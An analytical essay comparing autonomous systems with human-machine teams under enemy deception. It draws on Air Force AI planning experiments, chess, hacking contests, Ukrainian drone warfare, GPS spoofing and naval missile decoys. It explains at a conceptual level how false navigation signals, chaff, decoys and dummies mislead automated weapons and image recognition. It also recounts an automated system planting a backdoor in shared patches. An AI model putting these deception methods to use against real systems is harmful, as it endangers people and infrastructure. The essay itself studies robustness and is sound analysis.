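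People whose plans were viable 48 per cent of the time may still have solved more than half the problems, because a commander needs only one good plan for each. If a team proposes three plans, each with an independent 48 per cent chance of being viable, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.52³, or 86 per cent. The commander still has to recognise the viable plan, and the team's mistakes are unlikely to be fully independent. The advantage in speed remains in any case.

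Generating courses of action is one of 13 steps in the Air Force's model for developing a plan that units can carry out. If software performed each step correctly 97 per cent of the time, and mistakes were independent, it would complete all 13 without error only 67 per cent of the time. People might catch some of those errors between steps. Ohlund said that none of the six tools was ready for operational use or could replace human planners.

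The published comparison is between plans from software and plans from people, so it doesn't show how well the two would have done together. One participant, Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, described some of the software's output as "about 80% solutions" that her team could build on. The Air Force gave no score for the edited plans, so it is unclear whether her team's changes made them better or worse.

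### Whether anyone tried to mislead the planning software

None of the public accounts of DASH describes an opponent who planted false reports, imitated a friendly unit or altered the data. The DASH-3 simulation could not handle weather properly, so the organisers introduced surprises by hand, telling participants about a closed airfield or a delay. This tests whether a planner can adapt to true information that arrives late. The simulation's poor handling of weather also made DASH-3 a weak test of the fault that Claude had described in DASH-2, where the software overlooked cloud.

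The Air Force combined three types of tool in a May 2026 experiment called MASH. The first type recommended actions units could take against a target, the second matched weapons to those actions, and the third built full plans. One captain said that with the software his team could complete five or six tasks in the 50 minutes to an hour it had needed for one, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools in latest battle management*. Ohlund said the early results resembled the previous ones, but the analysis was still under way when he described them.

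Henley (2026) reports in *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint to ensure mission* that operators at MASH had instructions to "stress-test the AI's decision logic". They did so as customers, with the developers sitting behind them to fix whatever they found. This is a good way to improve a product, but an enemy would keep a weakness secret until exploiting it would do the most damage.

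A later DASH in 2026 came a little closer to the conditions of facing a real opponent. The organisers changed the rules of engagement during the scenario and included problems based on game theory, in which the best choice depends on what the other side does. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration in latest DASH* quotes an officer from a squadron that plays the enemy in training, but only about cooperation between the services. The article reports no scores and no attempt to deceive the software.

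DASH is strong evidence that software can produce plans faster than people, and moderate evidence that a well-prepared tool can produce better plans for unfamiliar problems. It provides no evidence of how the same tools would perform on reports that an enemy had falsified.

### When the person stops adding anything

Chess has the longest record of mixed teams. Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, played the first prominent match between computer-assisted players in 1998, a year after he lost to IBM's Deep Blue. In 2005 an online "freestyle" tournament admitted people, programs and any combination of the two. Two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won it with three ordinary computers, against opponents who included grandmasters with their own computers. In *The Chess Master and the Computer* (2010), Kasparov attributed their win to their skill in directing the programs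 to analyze particular positions deeply.

The amateurs could help because the programs had weaknesses that a person could find. A player could compare several programs, notice where they disagreed and make them search further. As the programs improved, they made fewer mistakes for a player to find. In correspondence chess, where players have days for each move and may use any program, nearly all top-level games now end in draws. A person who overrules a leading program today is much more likely to introduce a mistake than to correct one.

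The chess results give strong reason to doubt that a human-machine team will always beat a machine. But unlike in war, chess players see the whole board and cannot disguise their pieces. Even with perfect information, a program that beats ordinary opponents may still lose to one who studies its mistakes, as later defeats of superhuman Go programs showed.

The pattern in chess also appears in experiments on much more varied tasks. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. It compared each human-AI team with whichever did better alone, the person or the software. On average the teams did worse by 0.23 standard deviations, though they did better than people working without software.

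Results varied around the average. Teams tended to do better than either people or software alone when the people were better to begin with, but adding a person tended to reduce performance when the software was better. Teams also tended to do worse on decision tasks and better on tasks that involved creating something, such as text. Choosing whether to fire is a decision, so on these results a team would gain most where the person is the better judge.

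A randomised trial with doctors had much the same result. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 doctors written cases to diagnose. Those with access to GPT-4, then a leading AI model, scored a median of 76 per cent, compared with 74 per cent for those without it. GPT-4 on its own scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. Models have become much stronger since, so it is probably even harder now for a person to improve on them in cases like these.

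A hypothetical calculation using the DASH-3 percentages suggests why deception could reverse the result. Suppose software produces good plans 97 per cent of the time. A reviewer rejects half of the bad plans and 5 per cent of the good ones, and replaces them with plans that are good 48 per cent of the time. The reviewer then lowers the share of good plans slightly, to about 95 per cent. Now suppose an enemy's false data cuts the software's rate to 70 per cent but doesn't affect the reviewer. The reviewer then raises the share of good plans to about 75 per cent.

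The last assumption is the doubtful one, because a reviewer who relies on the same false data may catch far fewer than half of the bad plans. The experiments that Vaccaro and her colleagues collected mostly measured ordinary errors, so they provide little evidence of how people cope with errors designed to look convincing.

Mixed teams can also fail because the person refuses the help. In DARPA tests of AI assistants in fighter cockpits, at least one pilot was convinced the assistant would endanger him and switched it off before it could do anything, according to The War Zone. A contest that counted his flight as a mixed team's would have measured a pilot flying alone.

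### Hacking contests

In computer security, where opponents are free to deceive, machines have competed without human intervention. At DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge in 2016, seven automated systems each defended a set of programs. They had to find flaws, repair their own copies and attack their rivals' copies. Mayhem, from the company ForAllSecure, won.

Competitors in the contest could also obtain and use one another's repaired programs. The third-placed system, built by the team Shellphish, inserted a hidden back door into its repairs so that it could break into any rival that copied them. A system that copied a repair only because it worked would have been vulnerable.

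Mayhem then entered that year's DEF CON Capture the Flag, a leading hacking competition, against 14 teams of people using their own software tools, and finished last. This is the closest thing to a direct contest between a machine acting alone and human-machine teams with deception allowed. But it was a single event, and automated hacking has changed enormously in the ten years since, so the result doesn't indicate who would win today.

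DARPA's more recent AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025, was again for automated systems only. The finalists found 54 of the flaws the organisers planted in widely used software and repaired 43. The systems did not attack one another, so the contest measured how well they could find and repair flaws without an opponent.

### Interceptor drones and the missing contest

Interceptor drones in Ukraine are the closest example from combat, because crews fly some by hand and let others steer themselves to the target. The Ukrainian council's success rate of over 60 per cent does not separate the two kinds, so it cannot be used to compare them.

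Even separate success rates for automated and manually steered drones could mislead. The newest automated drones will look better than they are if the best crews receive them, and worse if crews save them for fast or difficult targets. A unit whose drones can fly the final approach under automated or manual control could avoid both problems by choosing between the two at random before each launch. That would still compare only two ways of steering, since a person would choose the target in both cases.

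The table shows which contests had a mixed team and which allowed an opponent to deceive the machine. "None reported" means that the organisers' public accounts describe no attempt to deceive it.

| Contest | Sides | Mixed team | Attempts to feed the machine something false |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaDogfight, 2020 | Software against software, then a pilot | No | Impossible under the rules |
| X-62A dogfights | Software against a pilot | No | None reported |
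| Swift drone races | Software against pilots | No | None reported |
| DASH-2, 2025 | People alone against people with software | Yes | None reported |
| DASH-3, 2025 | Software's plans against people's plans | No separate score | None reported |
| Cyber Grand Challenge, 2016 | Software against software | No | Yes |
| DEF CON, 2016 | Software against people with tools | Yes | Allowed |

Of these contests, only the one at DEF CON set a machine-only side against a mixed one while an opponent was free to deceive both. The Air Force could run such a contest fairly cheaply. Its researchers already have software that lets them swap one company's planning tool for another during an experiment, and crews of battle managers who know the scenarios. They would need to add a side that carries out the software's first choice without review, and a group of people to falsify some of the reports that both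 sides receive.

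## Cutting the control link and falsifying navigation

No published account of the dogfights or the planning experiments mentions interference with the participants' own signals, but both armies in Ukraine jam and falsify signals every day. Their experience offers some support to both sides of the argument. Jamming favours a weapon that can finish an attack without its operator, but false navigation signals can send a weapon to the wrong place, and nobody will notice if no operator is watching.

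### What jamming takes away

Many of the small attack drones in Ukraine are first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers by watching live video from the drone's camera. The video and the pilot's commands both travel by radio. Russian units protect valuable equipment with portable jammers that reach about 200 to 300 metres, according to *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 study by the Washington think tank CSIS, which interviewed Ukrainian officials and drone makers. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour crosses 250 metres in nine seconds, so the jammer needs to block the radio link only for those nine seconds, when the pilot has to aim.

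The link can also fail without enemy interference. Hills and buildings block it, and the commander of Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces, Colonel Vadym Sukharevskyi, said Ukrainian jammers often interfere with Ukrainian drones. Even a working link can be slow. CSIS reports delays of two to three seconds, during which a truck travelling at 40 kilometres an hour moves 22 to 33 metres.

Drones can be made to withstand jamming without autonomy. The American company Skydio first sent Ukraine drones that used fixed radio frequencies, which Russian jammers disrupted, and then developed a model that resists jamming. Other drones trail a fibre-optic cable, so there is no radio link to jam and the pilot stays in control until impact. Where a cable is practical, jamming is therefore no reason to remove the pilot. However, the cable's weight reduces the explosives a drone can carry and shortens its flight,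 as Bondar explains in *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (2026).

### Finishing an attack on a target a person chose

Ukraine and Russia both use terminal guidance, software that steers a drone over the last stretch to its target. With VGI-9, a widely used Ukrainian system, the pilot flies to the area, finds a target on the screen and switches on the lock. The software then flies the drone to the point the pilot selected. The pilot can nudge the drone towards thinner armour while the control link lasts, and the attack continues if the link fails. If jamming starts before the pilot has found a target, a "cruise control" mode holds the drone's height, speed and direction until it has crossed the jammed area. A similar module from another Ukrainian company, The Fourth Law, costs about $50 to $100.

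Locking on to a target works against portable jammers because the pilot can do it from outside their range. Russia's Molniya, a cheap drone made of foam and plywood, uses the same approach. After its operator locks on, the software follows a moving object that stands out from the background. Bondar notes that the software does not classify what it is following, so if it slipped from a truck to a passing car, it could not detect the error. All mass-produced versions of the Molniya now have basic software of this kind. Russian media reported about 2,200 launches of one version, the Molniya-2, in September 2025.

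In Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, a programmer with Ukraine's National Guard calls such functions "task-level autonomy". *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones* (McAuliffe, 2026) gives an example from November 2025, when a Ukrainian drone lost its control link but still completed its attack on a target a person had chosen.

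Outside observers can find it hard to tell whether software or a pilot flew the final approach. The maker of Russia's Lancet drone says a Lancet hit a fast Ukrainian naval drone, and Russian reports describe the upgraded Lancet as much better at guiding itself. Ukrainian specialists who examined the footage told Bondar that the flight path looked more like a person was steering.

CSIS estimates that drone strikes succeed 10 to 20 per cent of the time without onboard guidance and 70 to 80 per cent with it. People from several Ukrainian military organisations and companies agreed with these figures in interviews, but they are not trial results. CSIS describes the gain as three to four times, although its own figures give a ratio of anywhere from 3.5 (70 against 20) to 8 (80 against 10). It also reports that a target now often takes one or two drones instead of eight or nine. That is consistent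 with the success rates, since a 12 per cent chance means an average of about eight drones per hit and a 75 per cent chance means 1.3.

The gain is smaller for highly skilled operators. The same study puts their success rate without guidance at 30 to 50 per cent, so guidance would multiply it by 1.4 to 2.7. Some interviewees make these systems, and adding guidance can also mean replacing an analogue camera with a digital one, so the software may not account for the whole gain. The measure of success is also fairly loose, because the software will probably hit a tank but not necessarily its weakest point.

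Even allowing generously for these problems, guidance probably helps a great deal. But a person chose the target whether or not guidance was used, so the figures support automating the last few hundred metres of the flight and do not show how well software would choose targets.

### Letting the machine choose

In a March 2025 CSIS study, Bondar found that no truly autonomous system was yet fighting in Ukraine. In a second study thirteen months later, Bondar concluded that Russia had "likely" fielded one, the V2U. The V2Us that Ukraine intercepted in June and July 2025 contained mobile network modems, which an operator could have used to send commands. Those intercepted in October and November had no modem or any other means of outside communication.

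This is much stronger evidence than a list of the drone's functions, because nobody could have picked or approved a target after launch. Someone could still have chosen a target before launch by loading the coordinates of a particular building. Bondar also cites an onboard computer powerful enough for image recognition, and reports that V2Us use visual markings to coordinate in groups.

Without a modem, the V2U has no control link to jam, but its users can't call it back. Bondar reports that Russia has kept using and modifying the drone despite civilian casualties. Intercepted drones can't be used to estimate a hit rate, because the ones that reached their targets blew up.

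More is known about how the machine chose its target in the ALMA test in Sweden in January 2026. ALMA is a low-cost attack drone from BAE Systems Bofors, with software from the Swedish company Scaleout Systems. People set the mission's limits and pressed a button to start it. The drone searched for about 200 seconds, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle above the other objects it found, flew to it and dropped an explosive. The mission took less than 320 seconds, according to Tom's Hardware's *Autonomous NATO strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano*.

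Tom's Hardware also says that the mission did not need communications, while Amir reports that the drone stayed connected throughout, with a pilot on standby. Both can be true if the pilot never used the link. In that case, the test is good evidence that the drone could choose a target without instructions, but weaker evidence that it would perform as well under jamming.

Scaleout's *From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026) explains the software through a demonstration at Karlskoga, at −18°C, which Tom's Hardware treats as a separate event. The software gives every detected object a weighted score, based on criteria people can set for each mission, and targets the highest-scoring object. The drone stores the target's estimated position and, if it loses sight of the target, flies there and searches again. Estimates from single pictures were off by 0.5 to 5 per cent, and averaging them reduced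 the error to one or two metres.

Scaleout acknowledges that heavy fog challenged its recognition software, and warns that camouflage and new types of target will make recognition less reliable over time. But it does not report the number of attempts or misses, or any test against disguised vehicles or dummy targets. The demonstration is therefore evidence that a small drone can carry out every step from search to pursuit by itself, but it does not show how often the drone would choose the right target when an enemy is trying to mislead it.

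The line between guiding a weapon and selecting its target is not always clear. McAuliffe describes a July strike in Zaporizhzhia in which people chose the area and software chose the aim point. People had in effect chosen the target if the area contained a single fuel depot, but the software had chosen it if the area was a stretch of road with mixed traffic.

A drone that needs no operator may still need satellite navigation. Scaleout's article opens with a drone flying without "GPS-assisted handholding", yet it lists GPS drift among the causes of error in the drone's position estimates. This suggests that satellite signals played some part in its navigation.

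### How a receiver comes to report a false position

Each navigation satellite broadcasts its position and the time. A receiver measures when the signal arrives and multiplies the travel time by the speed of light to get a distance. Its own clock is slightly wrong, so each measured distance contains the same unknown error:

measured distance = true distance to the satellite + speed of light × clock error

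The receiver must solve for four unknowns, its three coordinates and its clock error, so it needs signals from at least four satellites. Small timing errors matter a great deal because light travels 300 metres in a millionth of a second.

The format of civilian navigation signals is public, and for most of their history they have carried no proof of who sent them. A receiver that accepts counterfeit signals timed to fit another place will calculate that place as its position. Receivers can check whether their measurements agree with one another, but a consistent set of false signals will pass that check, and the receiver will report the false position as it would a true one. Under jamming, by contrast, it usually loses its position altogether, which at least warns the autopilot that something is wrong.

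In June 2012 a University of Texas team tested false navigation signals on a drone in flight at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico, at the invitation of the US Department of Homeland Security. *Drone Hack* (Shepard, Bhatti and Humphreys, 2012) describes the target as an unmodified drone weighing about 10 pounds, similar to those that police forces used. It hovered about 60 feet above the ground, roughly 620 metres from the team's transmitter. The false signals made the drone appear to be rising, so its autopilot flew it downwards. A safety pilot stood by to stop it from drifting out of control.

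The drone estimated its height by combining an altimeter reading with vertical speed from GPS. It ignored the height from GPS, which should have given it some protection, but the false vertical speed was enough to force it down in the last three demonstrations. An independent sensor gives limited protection if the software combines its readings with false ones.

Shepard and colleagues achieved short-term control of a drone in all three dimensions in tests at White Sands and at the university. They considered it easy to make a drone crash this way but hard to steer one precisely, because the attacker has to know the drone's true position to within metres at every moment. A defender stopping an attack drone rarely needs that much control, since a crash or a miss is enough.

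### The drone that Iran captured

Six months before the White Sands test, Iran captured an American RQ-170 surveillance drone with only minor damage. An Iranian engineer claimed that Iran first jammed the drone's control link, which made it switch to an autopilot that relied on GPS to fly home to Afghanistan. Iran then supplied false coordinates that placed the drone near its base, he said, and it landed in Iran. If that is what happened, jamming cut off the people who might have noticed the problem, and spoofing exploited the drone's automatic response.

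Shepard and colleagues found the claim highly questionable, because the drone should have been using encrypted military signals, which are extremely difficult to counterfeit. Some experts suggested that it might have switched to civilian signals when Iran jammed the military ones. According to Inside GNSS, neither the CIA, which operated the drone, nor the Department of Defense has explained the capture. The light damage suggests a fairly controlled landing, but an autopilot handling a malfunction might also have managed that. The Texas tests show that the last step of the Iranian account is possible with a civilian receiver, but they are little evidence that it happened to this drone.

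### Diverting attack drones over Ukraine

Ukraine has used false signals on a far larger scale against Shahed-type drones, and some have flown off into Russia or Belarus. The Ukrainian Air Force's daily counts have sometimes listed drones that disappeared from tracking without being shot down, and sometimes given a single total for drones shot down or "suppressed". Neither count measures how often spoofing works. A drone can disappear because it accepted a false position, jamming left it with no position, its engine failed, or it was a dummy that ran out of fuel.

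If 30 of 100 drones disappear and 12 of those 30 were dummies or had mechanical faults, electronic warfare stopped at most 18, and spoofing may account for only some of those. The Air Force also has an interest in reporting that its defences work. Spoofing probably diverts some drones, but the public counts are too coarse to show what share.

Distance makes this kind of error more dangerous. One expert told UNN that if a drone has to fly 200 kilometres by itself, a system error could make it a threat to friendly forces or civilians. He was talking about errors in general, but an enemy who can falsify the drone's position can cause one deliberately.

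### What each defence leaves open

Authentication adds a digital signature that an outsider can't forge. Civilian GPS had no such signature in 2012, and Shepard and colleagues noted that the methods proposed at the time left five minutes between checks of each satellite's signal. A drone flying at 180 kilometres an hour covers 15 kilometres in that time. Europe's Galileo satellites have since begun to sign the navigation data in their open signal. The signature proves who wrote the data but not that it arrived directly from the satellite, so a delayed copy of a genuine signal can still mislead a receiver. Authentication doesn't stop jamming either.

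An antenna array uses several antennas to work out where signals come from. Real satellite signals arrive from across the sky, while counterfeit signals from one transmitter all arrive from the same direction. The array can reduce its sensitivity in that direction. Russia has fitted arrays to its Shahed-type drones, so a method that diverted earlier drones may work less well against later ones. Arrays add cost and weight, and each can block only a limited number of directions at once.

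Inertial sensors measure acceleration and rotation without an outside signal, so a drone can compare the movement they record with the movement its satellite receiver reports. A sudden jump in the reported position would stand out, but small errors in the inertial measurements build up over time. In a simplified case, a constant error b in measured acceleration produces a position error of ½bt² after t seconds. If b is 0.01 metres per second squared, the error is 18 metres after one minute but 7.2 kilometres after 20 minutes. CSIS describes a 60-kilometre-wide belt of Russian electronic warfare systems along the border, which a drone flying at 180 kilometres an hour would take 20 minutes to cross. By then, a sensor with this error could not reveal a false position a few kilometres from the true one.

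Ukraine's long-range drones deal with this by comparing what their sensors see with satellite images and terrain data loaded before take-off. Irina Terekh, chief executive of the Ukrainian manufacturer Fire Point, told UNN that her company uses this matching for the final correction, though she wants a person to make the final decision. The final approach of the Lyutyi, a Ukrainian drone that attacks oil refineries deep inside Russia, is mainly manual.

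Image matching depends on recognisable ground and a clear view. Fog, darkness, fresh snow and outdated images can defeat it, and open water has little to match. Height can also limit navigation by camera. Skydio's drones track their own movement by following features on the ground, and at first this worked only below 30 metres because the cameras could not pick out enough features from higher up. The company later raised the limit to 300 metres.

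Drones could also navigate by local variations in the Earth's magnetic field. Shephard's *US military plans multi-UAV trials with Northrop Grumman quantum-navigated Lumberjack* reports that a branch of the US military is preparing to test this on several drones.

All of these methods give the drone another source of information about its position. A person watching live video can do the same if he notices a river where the map shows a town. But he needs a working link, and an enemy able to send false navigation signals can probably jam the link as well. The need for a second source is therefore a weaker argument for human supervision on long flights through jamming than on short flights with a reliable link.

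A drone that detects false signals also needs another way to navigate. Shepard and colleagues recommended combining detection with a navigation mode that works without GPS. Ordering the drone to return to base is not enough, because it needs its position to find the way back.

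## Decoys and other countermeasures against homing weapons

A weapon that reaches the right area still has to pick out its target, and an enemy can interfere with that step as well. From 1943 Allied ships towed noisemakers to draw off German torpedoes that steered by the sound of propellers. Since 1967 navies have also fired homing missiles at one another's ships and tried to mislead the missiles fired at their own. A crew decides to launch such a missile, but its seeker usually selects the target automatically. These weapons therefore have the longest combat record of any automated system facing deliberate deception.

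### How a seeker chooses its target

A radar seeker sends out pulses and receives their echoes. An echo that returns after 20 millionths of a second comes from something 3 kilometres away, and the antenna measures its direction. The seeker uses only echoes from within a gate, a small window of distance and direction around the target's predicted position. A simple seeker steers towards the strongest echo in the gate, or towards the average position of all the echoes in it, weighted by their strength.

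Chaff can mislead a radar seeker that steers for the average position of the echoes it receives, weighted by their strength. It consists of thin metal or metal-coated strips, cut to about half the radar's wavelength so that each reflects strongly for its size. Suppose a ship fires a cloud of chaff whose echo is three times as strong as its own, and the cloud ends up 200 metres away. The seeker will steer for a point 3/(3 + 1) × 200 = 150 metres from the ship. Once the ship is outside the seeker's gate, the region it tracks, only the cloud remains inside. A ship can also fire chaff early, so that the seeker finds several false targets, or transmit copies of the seeker's own pulses with a growing delay, which makes the ship appear to move away.

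Chaff slows almost at once in the air, so a seeker that measures speed can tell it from a fast aircraft. Some aircraft therefore tow a decoy, a small transmitter on a cable that sends the missile's radar a stronger signal than the aircraft's own echo. The decoy moves as fast as the aircraft, so the seeker can't tell them apart by speed.

Early infrared seekers steered toward the brightest heat source in view, usually an engine exhaust, so a brighter flare could draw them away. An image-matching seeker compares the camera's picture with stored pictures, or with features learned from many examples, and accepts an object as a target if the match scores above a threshold. An enemy can put out dummies that score above the threshold or disguise real targets so they score below it. Raising the threshold makes the seeker reject more dummies, but also more disguised targets.

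### The missile battles of 1973

In 1967 Egypt sank the Israeli destroyer *Eilat* with four Soviet-made Styx missiles, three of which hit. The attack surprised the crew, who did nothing to stop the missiles. Israel's engineers had to design a defence without having examined a Styx. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Navy*, one of them tried to imagine what electronics his Soviet counterpart would have put in it. He proposed equipment that would measure the wavelength and pulse rate of the missile's radar and send back similar signals, to drown out the real echo or make the missile follow a false one. He also proposed rockets that fired chaff. Mosaic's *How Israel Spirited Five Boats Out of France and Transformed Naval Warfare* (2020) names him as Herut Tzemah, the navy's chief electronics officer, and notes that only combat could test his guesses.

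That test took place off the Syrian port of Latakia on the night of 6 October 1973, in the first battle between missile boats. Syria's Styx missile had a range of about 25 nautical miles and Israel's Gabriel about 12. A boat travelling at 30 knots needs 26 minutes to cover the difference, and until then it can only defend itself. The Syrians fired first and missed. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Weapon Systems* (1976) gives 23:35 as the time of the first Gabriel launch, and within half an hour Syria had lost two of its Styx-armed boats.

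John Schulte, a US Navy lieutenant, collected the results of this and other battles in his master's thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School, *An Analysis of the Historical Effectiveness of Anti-Ship Cruise Missiles* (1994). He counts eight Styx missiles fired that night with no hits, and 11 Gabriels with six hits. Over the whole war, he counts 47 Styx with no hits and 50 Gabriels with 19 hits.

The 47 misses are weaker evidence that the countermeasures worked than they appear. The missiles all had similar seekers and flew in salvos, so a trick that worked on one would probably work on the rest. If each missile were an independent trial, a true hit rate above about 6 per cent would be hard to reconcile with 47 misses. But the Arab boats fired Styx in six separate engagements, and six failures out of six are compatible with as much as a 39 per cent chance of at least one hit per engagement.

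The small size of the Israeli boats may also explain some of the misses, because the Soviet Union designed the Styx to attack large ships. In 1970 Egypt fired four at an Israeli fishing boat about a third of the size of a patrol boat. None hit, although a near miss sank the boat. The Styx did well against larger ships that did not defend themselves. In 1971 India fired seven at ships and installations in and near Karachi harbour, and six hit a target. Decoys and jamming probably deserve much of the credit in 1973, but the record is not enough to separate their effect from that of the boats' size.

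The early Gabriel also required more work from its crew than the Styx did. It homed on reflections from the launching boat's radar, so the crew had to keep that radar on the target. The Styx carried its own radar and selected a target from the echoes. The war is a poor test of an autonomous seeker against a human-machine team, because the two sides' countermeasures differed too much for the results to show what the crews contributed. The crews' involvement also did not prevent mistakes. Syrian boats hid behind merchant ships and darted out to fire, and four Gabriels hit merchant ships.

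### Hit rates with and without a defence

Schulte divided the targets of anti-ship missiles into those that could not defend themselves, those that had defences but did not use them, and those that used them. His later rates start with the attack on the British destroyer HMS *Sheffield* in May 1982, but the figure for undefended ships also includes earlier attacks in the Iran-Iraq War.

| Target | Hits, 1967–1992 | Hit rate | Later hit rate |
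|---|---|---|---|
| No defences | 57.5 of 63 | 91% | 98% |
| Defences not used | 26 of 38 | 68% | 63% |
| Defences used | 32 of 121 | 26% | 45% |

The half is for the near miss that sank the fishing boat. The gap between the first and last rows exaggerates what defences achieve, because most of the undefended ships were tankers and freighters that Iraq and Iran attacked in the 1980s. Tankers are large, and an attacker who expects no reply can fire from the ideal distance. Comparing the second and third rows is fairer. For the French Exocet missile alone, Schulte's tables give five hits from seven shots at ships that failed to use their defences and one from four at ships that used them. Schulte lists a missile that missed HMS *Penelope* as a Gabriel, so the seven shots exclude it, but its type is uncertain. If it was an Exocet, the first figure becomes five from eight. These numbers are very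 small, but here too a smaller share of missiles hit the ships that used their defences.

The 26 per cent hit rate comes mostly from the 97 missiles fired in the 1973 war. Without them, the rate against ships that defended themselves is 13 of 24, or 54 per cent. Schulte saw the rise to 45 per cent after 1982 as a trend in the missile's favour, but that figure rests on only 20 shots, and eight of the nine hits were on Libyan and Iranian boats. He had no evidence that the Libyan crews had tried to stop the missiles, but assumed they had because he thought they must have expected an attack. The rise may therefore owe more to who was under attack than to better seekers.

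His clearest finding is that in every engagement where he judged that an alert crew had used decoys and jamming, the whole salvo missed the ship it was aimed at. He found only one confirmed case of a ship or its escort shooting down a missile.

A missile decoyed away from one ship can still hit another. On 25 May 1982, off the Falkland Islands, HMS *Ambuscade* fired chaff at two incoming Exocets, which turned away from her. The missiles flew through the cloud, kept searching for a target and both hit the *Atlantic Conveyor*, a merchant ship carrying helicopters. Twelve people died and the ship later sank. Schulte's tables count the same two missiles as two failures against a defended ship and two hits on another. Today's autonomous drones could also find a second target. Sweden's ALMA drone is programmed to search again if it loses its target, so a decoy that only breaks its lock may send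 it towards something else.

Countermeasures also have to be ready. On USS *Stark* in 1987, the crew received permission to arm the chaff launchers as the Iraqi pilot was firing his second missile, according to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Stark Report*. They put the ship's Phalanx gun in standby mode only about a minute before the first missile struck. The next year, the crews of three American warships and a helicopter saw an Iranian boat launch a Harpoon missile and immediately released chaff. The missile flew past USS *Wainwright*.

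### The Phalanx gun that fired on chaff

Chaff can also deceive a friendly machine. On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, the battleship USS *Missouri* was off Kuwait shelling Iraqi positions. It fired chaff, and the Phalanx on the frigate USS *Jarrett*, in automatic mode, shot at the chaff. GulfLINK's *Friendly-fire Incidents*, a US Defense Department account, puts the frigate two to three miles away and cites an estimate by *Missouri*'s former executive officer that four rounds hit the battleship. One went through a guest cabin, but nobody was hurt.

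Accounts differ on how it happened. GulfLINK says that the gun malfunctioned during a real attack by an Iraqi Silkworm missile, which the British destroyer HMS *Gloucester* shot down. Parken (2023), in *Battleship Missouri’s Sailors Brace For Incoming Missiles In Intense Desert Storm Video*, puts the accident later the same day, after *Gloucester* had left. In this version, the crew of another British destroyer saw smoke from an oil well that Iraqi troops had blown up and warned that a missile was probably coming. *Missouri* fired chaff, which drifted between the two American ships, and the gun locked on to it.

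If Parken is right, a human mistake came before the machine's. The crews reacted sensibly to a warning they could not safely ignore, but nobody had made sure that the frigate's gun would work safely around the battleship's chaff. A supervisor could in theory have stopped the gun, but it fired only a quick burst, at about 50 rounds a second for the models of that period, which left almost no time to intervene. Switching it out of automatic mode before releasing the chaff would have prevented the accident, but would also have slowed the frigate's defence if the missile had been real.

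Five years later a Japanese destroyer's Phalanx shot down an American aircraft that was towing a target for it. TWZ's *The Last Time A Japanese Warship Shot Down A U.S. Navy Plane* attributes this to the crew, who aimed at the aircraft instead of the target behind it. The weather was clear, and nobody was trying to deceive the crew.

### Tyres, decoy drones and dummies

Satellite pictures from 2023 show car tyres on the wings of Russian bombers. Observers first took the tyres for crude protection against small drones. In 2024 Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said that image-recognition software has trouble identifying an aircraft with tyres on its wings. The tyres break up the outline and the patterns of light and shade that the software uses. Russia has not published any test of this, and no missile is publicly known to have missed because of the tyres.

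If the tyres do work, the effect may not last long. A developer can add pictures of bombers with tyres to the training set, as Maven's developers added satellite images of Ukraine. People can also recognise the bombers despite the tyres. In June 2025 Ukraine smuggled small drones close to Russian airbases and attacked parked bombers, and video from the drones shows strikes on aircraft with tyres on their wings. Ukrainian pilots steered the drones over mobile phone networks, with software to take over if the connection failed. But the pilots knew which airfield they were over, so the attack shows little about whether a person could find such a bomber in an unfamiliar place.

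Russia also sends cheap decoy drones, such as the Gerbera, among its Shaheds. These decoys are made of foam and plywood, are shaped like Shaheds and can carry a reflector that enlarges their radar echo. An interceptor that has learned to recognise Shaheds from video could easily chase a decoy, and an operator with the same radar track and a distant camera picture could do the same. Defenders who correctly identify a Gerbera must still decide whether to shoot it down, because some carry cameras or small warheads.

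Dummies on the ground matter more as drones begin to select their own targets. LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток уже неможливо* (2026) reports that a Russian Molniya drone killed three people at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July, and that analysis of the wreckage showed the drone had selected its target by itself. Basic Molniyas only follow an object the operator has locked on to. In March, members of Ukraine's Khartiia brigade described using the Bumblebee, a drone from Eric Schmidt's company Swift Beat. It can select a particular target from a stored set, lock on and attack, with or without a pilot.

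LB.ua also asked Maksym Savanevskyi whether an enemy can deceive this kind of guidance. His company, The Fourth Law, makes such guidance, so a buyer should want independent tests before relying on what it says about decoys. Neither army publishes how often its drones dive on decoys.

Some drones rank targets in a way that could make even a poor dummy effective. If the software multiplies each object's value by its confidence in the identification, a real truck with a value of 3 and 90 per cent confidence scores 2.7. A dummy air defence launcher with a value of 10 scores 4, even if the software is only 40 per cent confident that it is real, so the drone attacks the dummy. ALMA's software also picks the highest-scoring object. Requiring a minimum confidence for any attack would protect against this trick, but the drone would then miss some real launchers under camouflage.

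### Find and fool

Peter Layton, an Australian defence analyst and air force reservist, built a theory of future combat around this problem. Layton (2021), in *Fighting Artificial Intelligence Battles*, sums up the military use of AI as "find and fool". He argues that learned systems are better and much faster than people at finding objects in a cluttered scene, but that an enemy can fool them and they work properly only in the conditions they were trained for.

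Layton describes how both defender and attacker can find the enemy and mislead it. The defender plants many cheap sensors in advance, so that software can learn what the area normally looks like and detect changes. Uncrewed vehicles with transmitters then move close to the attacker, jam its sensors and mislead it about where the defenders are. These vehicles are cheap enough to lose and harder to hit than a fixed jammer. The attacker sends in many small units, some to find targets and others to mislead the defender. Layton assumes that the enemy's AI may be as good as one's own, since companies sell the technology worldwide.

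Layton concludes that AI must work in a team with people, because each can make up for the other's weaknesses. In his decision cycle, software senses the situation and predicts what the enemy will do, a person approves, and software sends out the orders. His argument is weakest at the approval step, because the prediction rests on the same sensor reports the enemy has been trying to falsify. He offers the scheme to start a debate and does not claim to have tested it.

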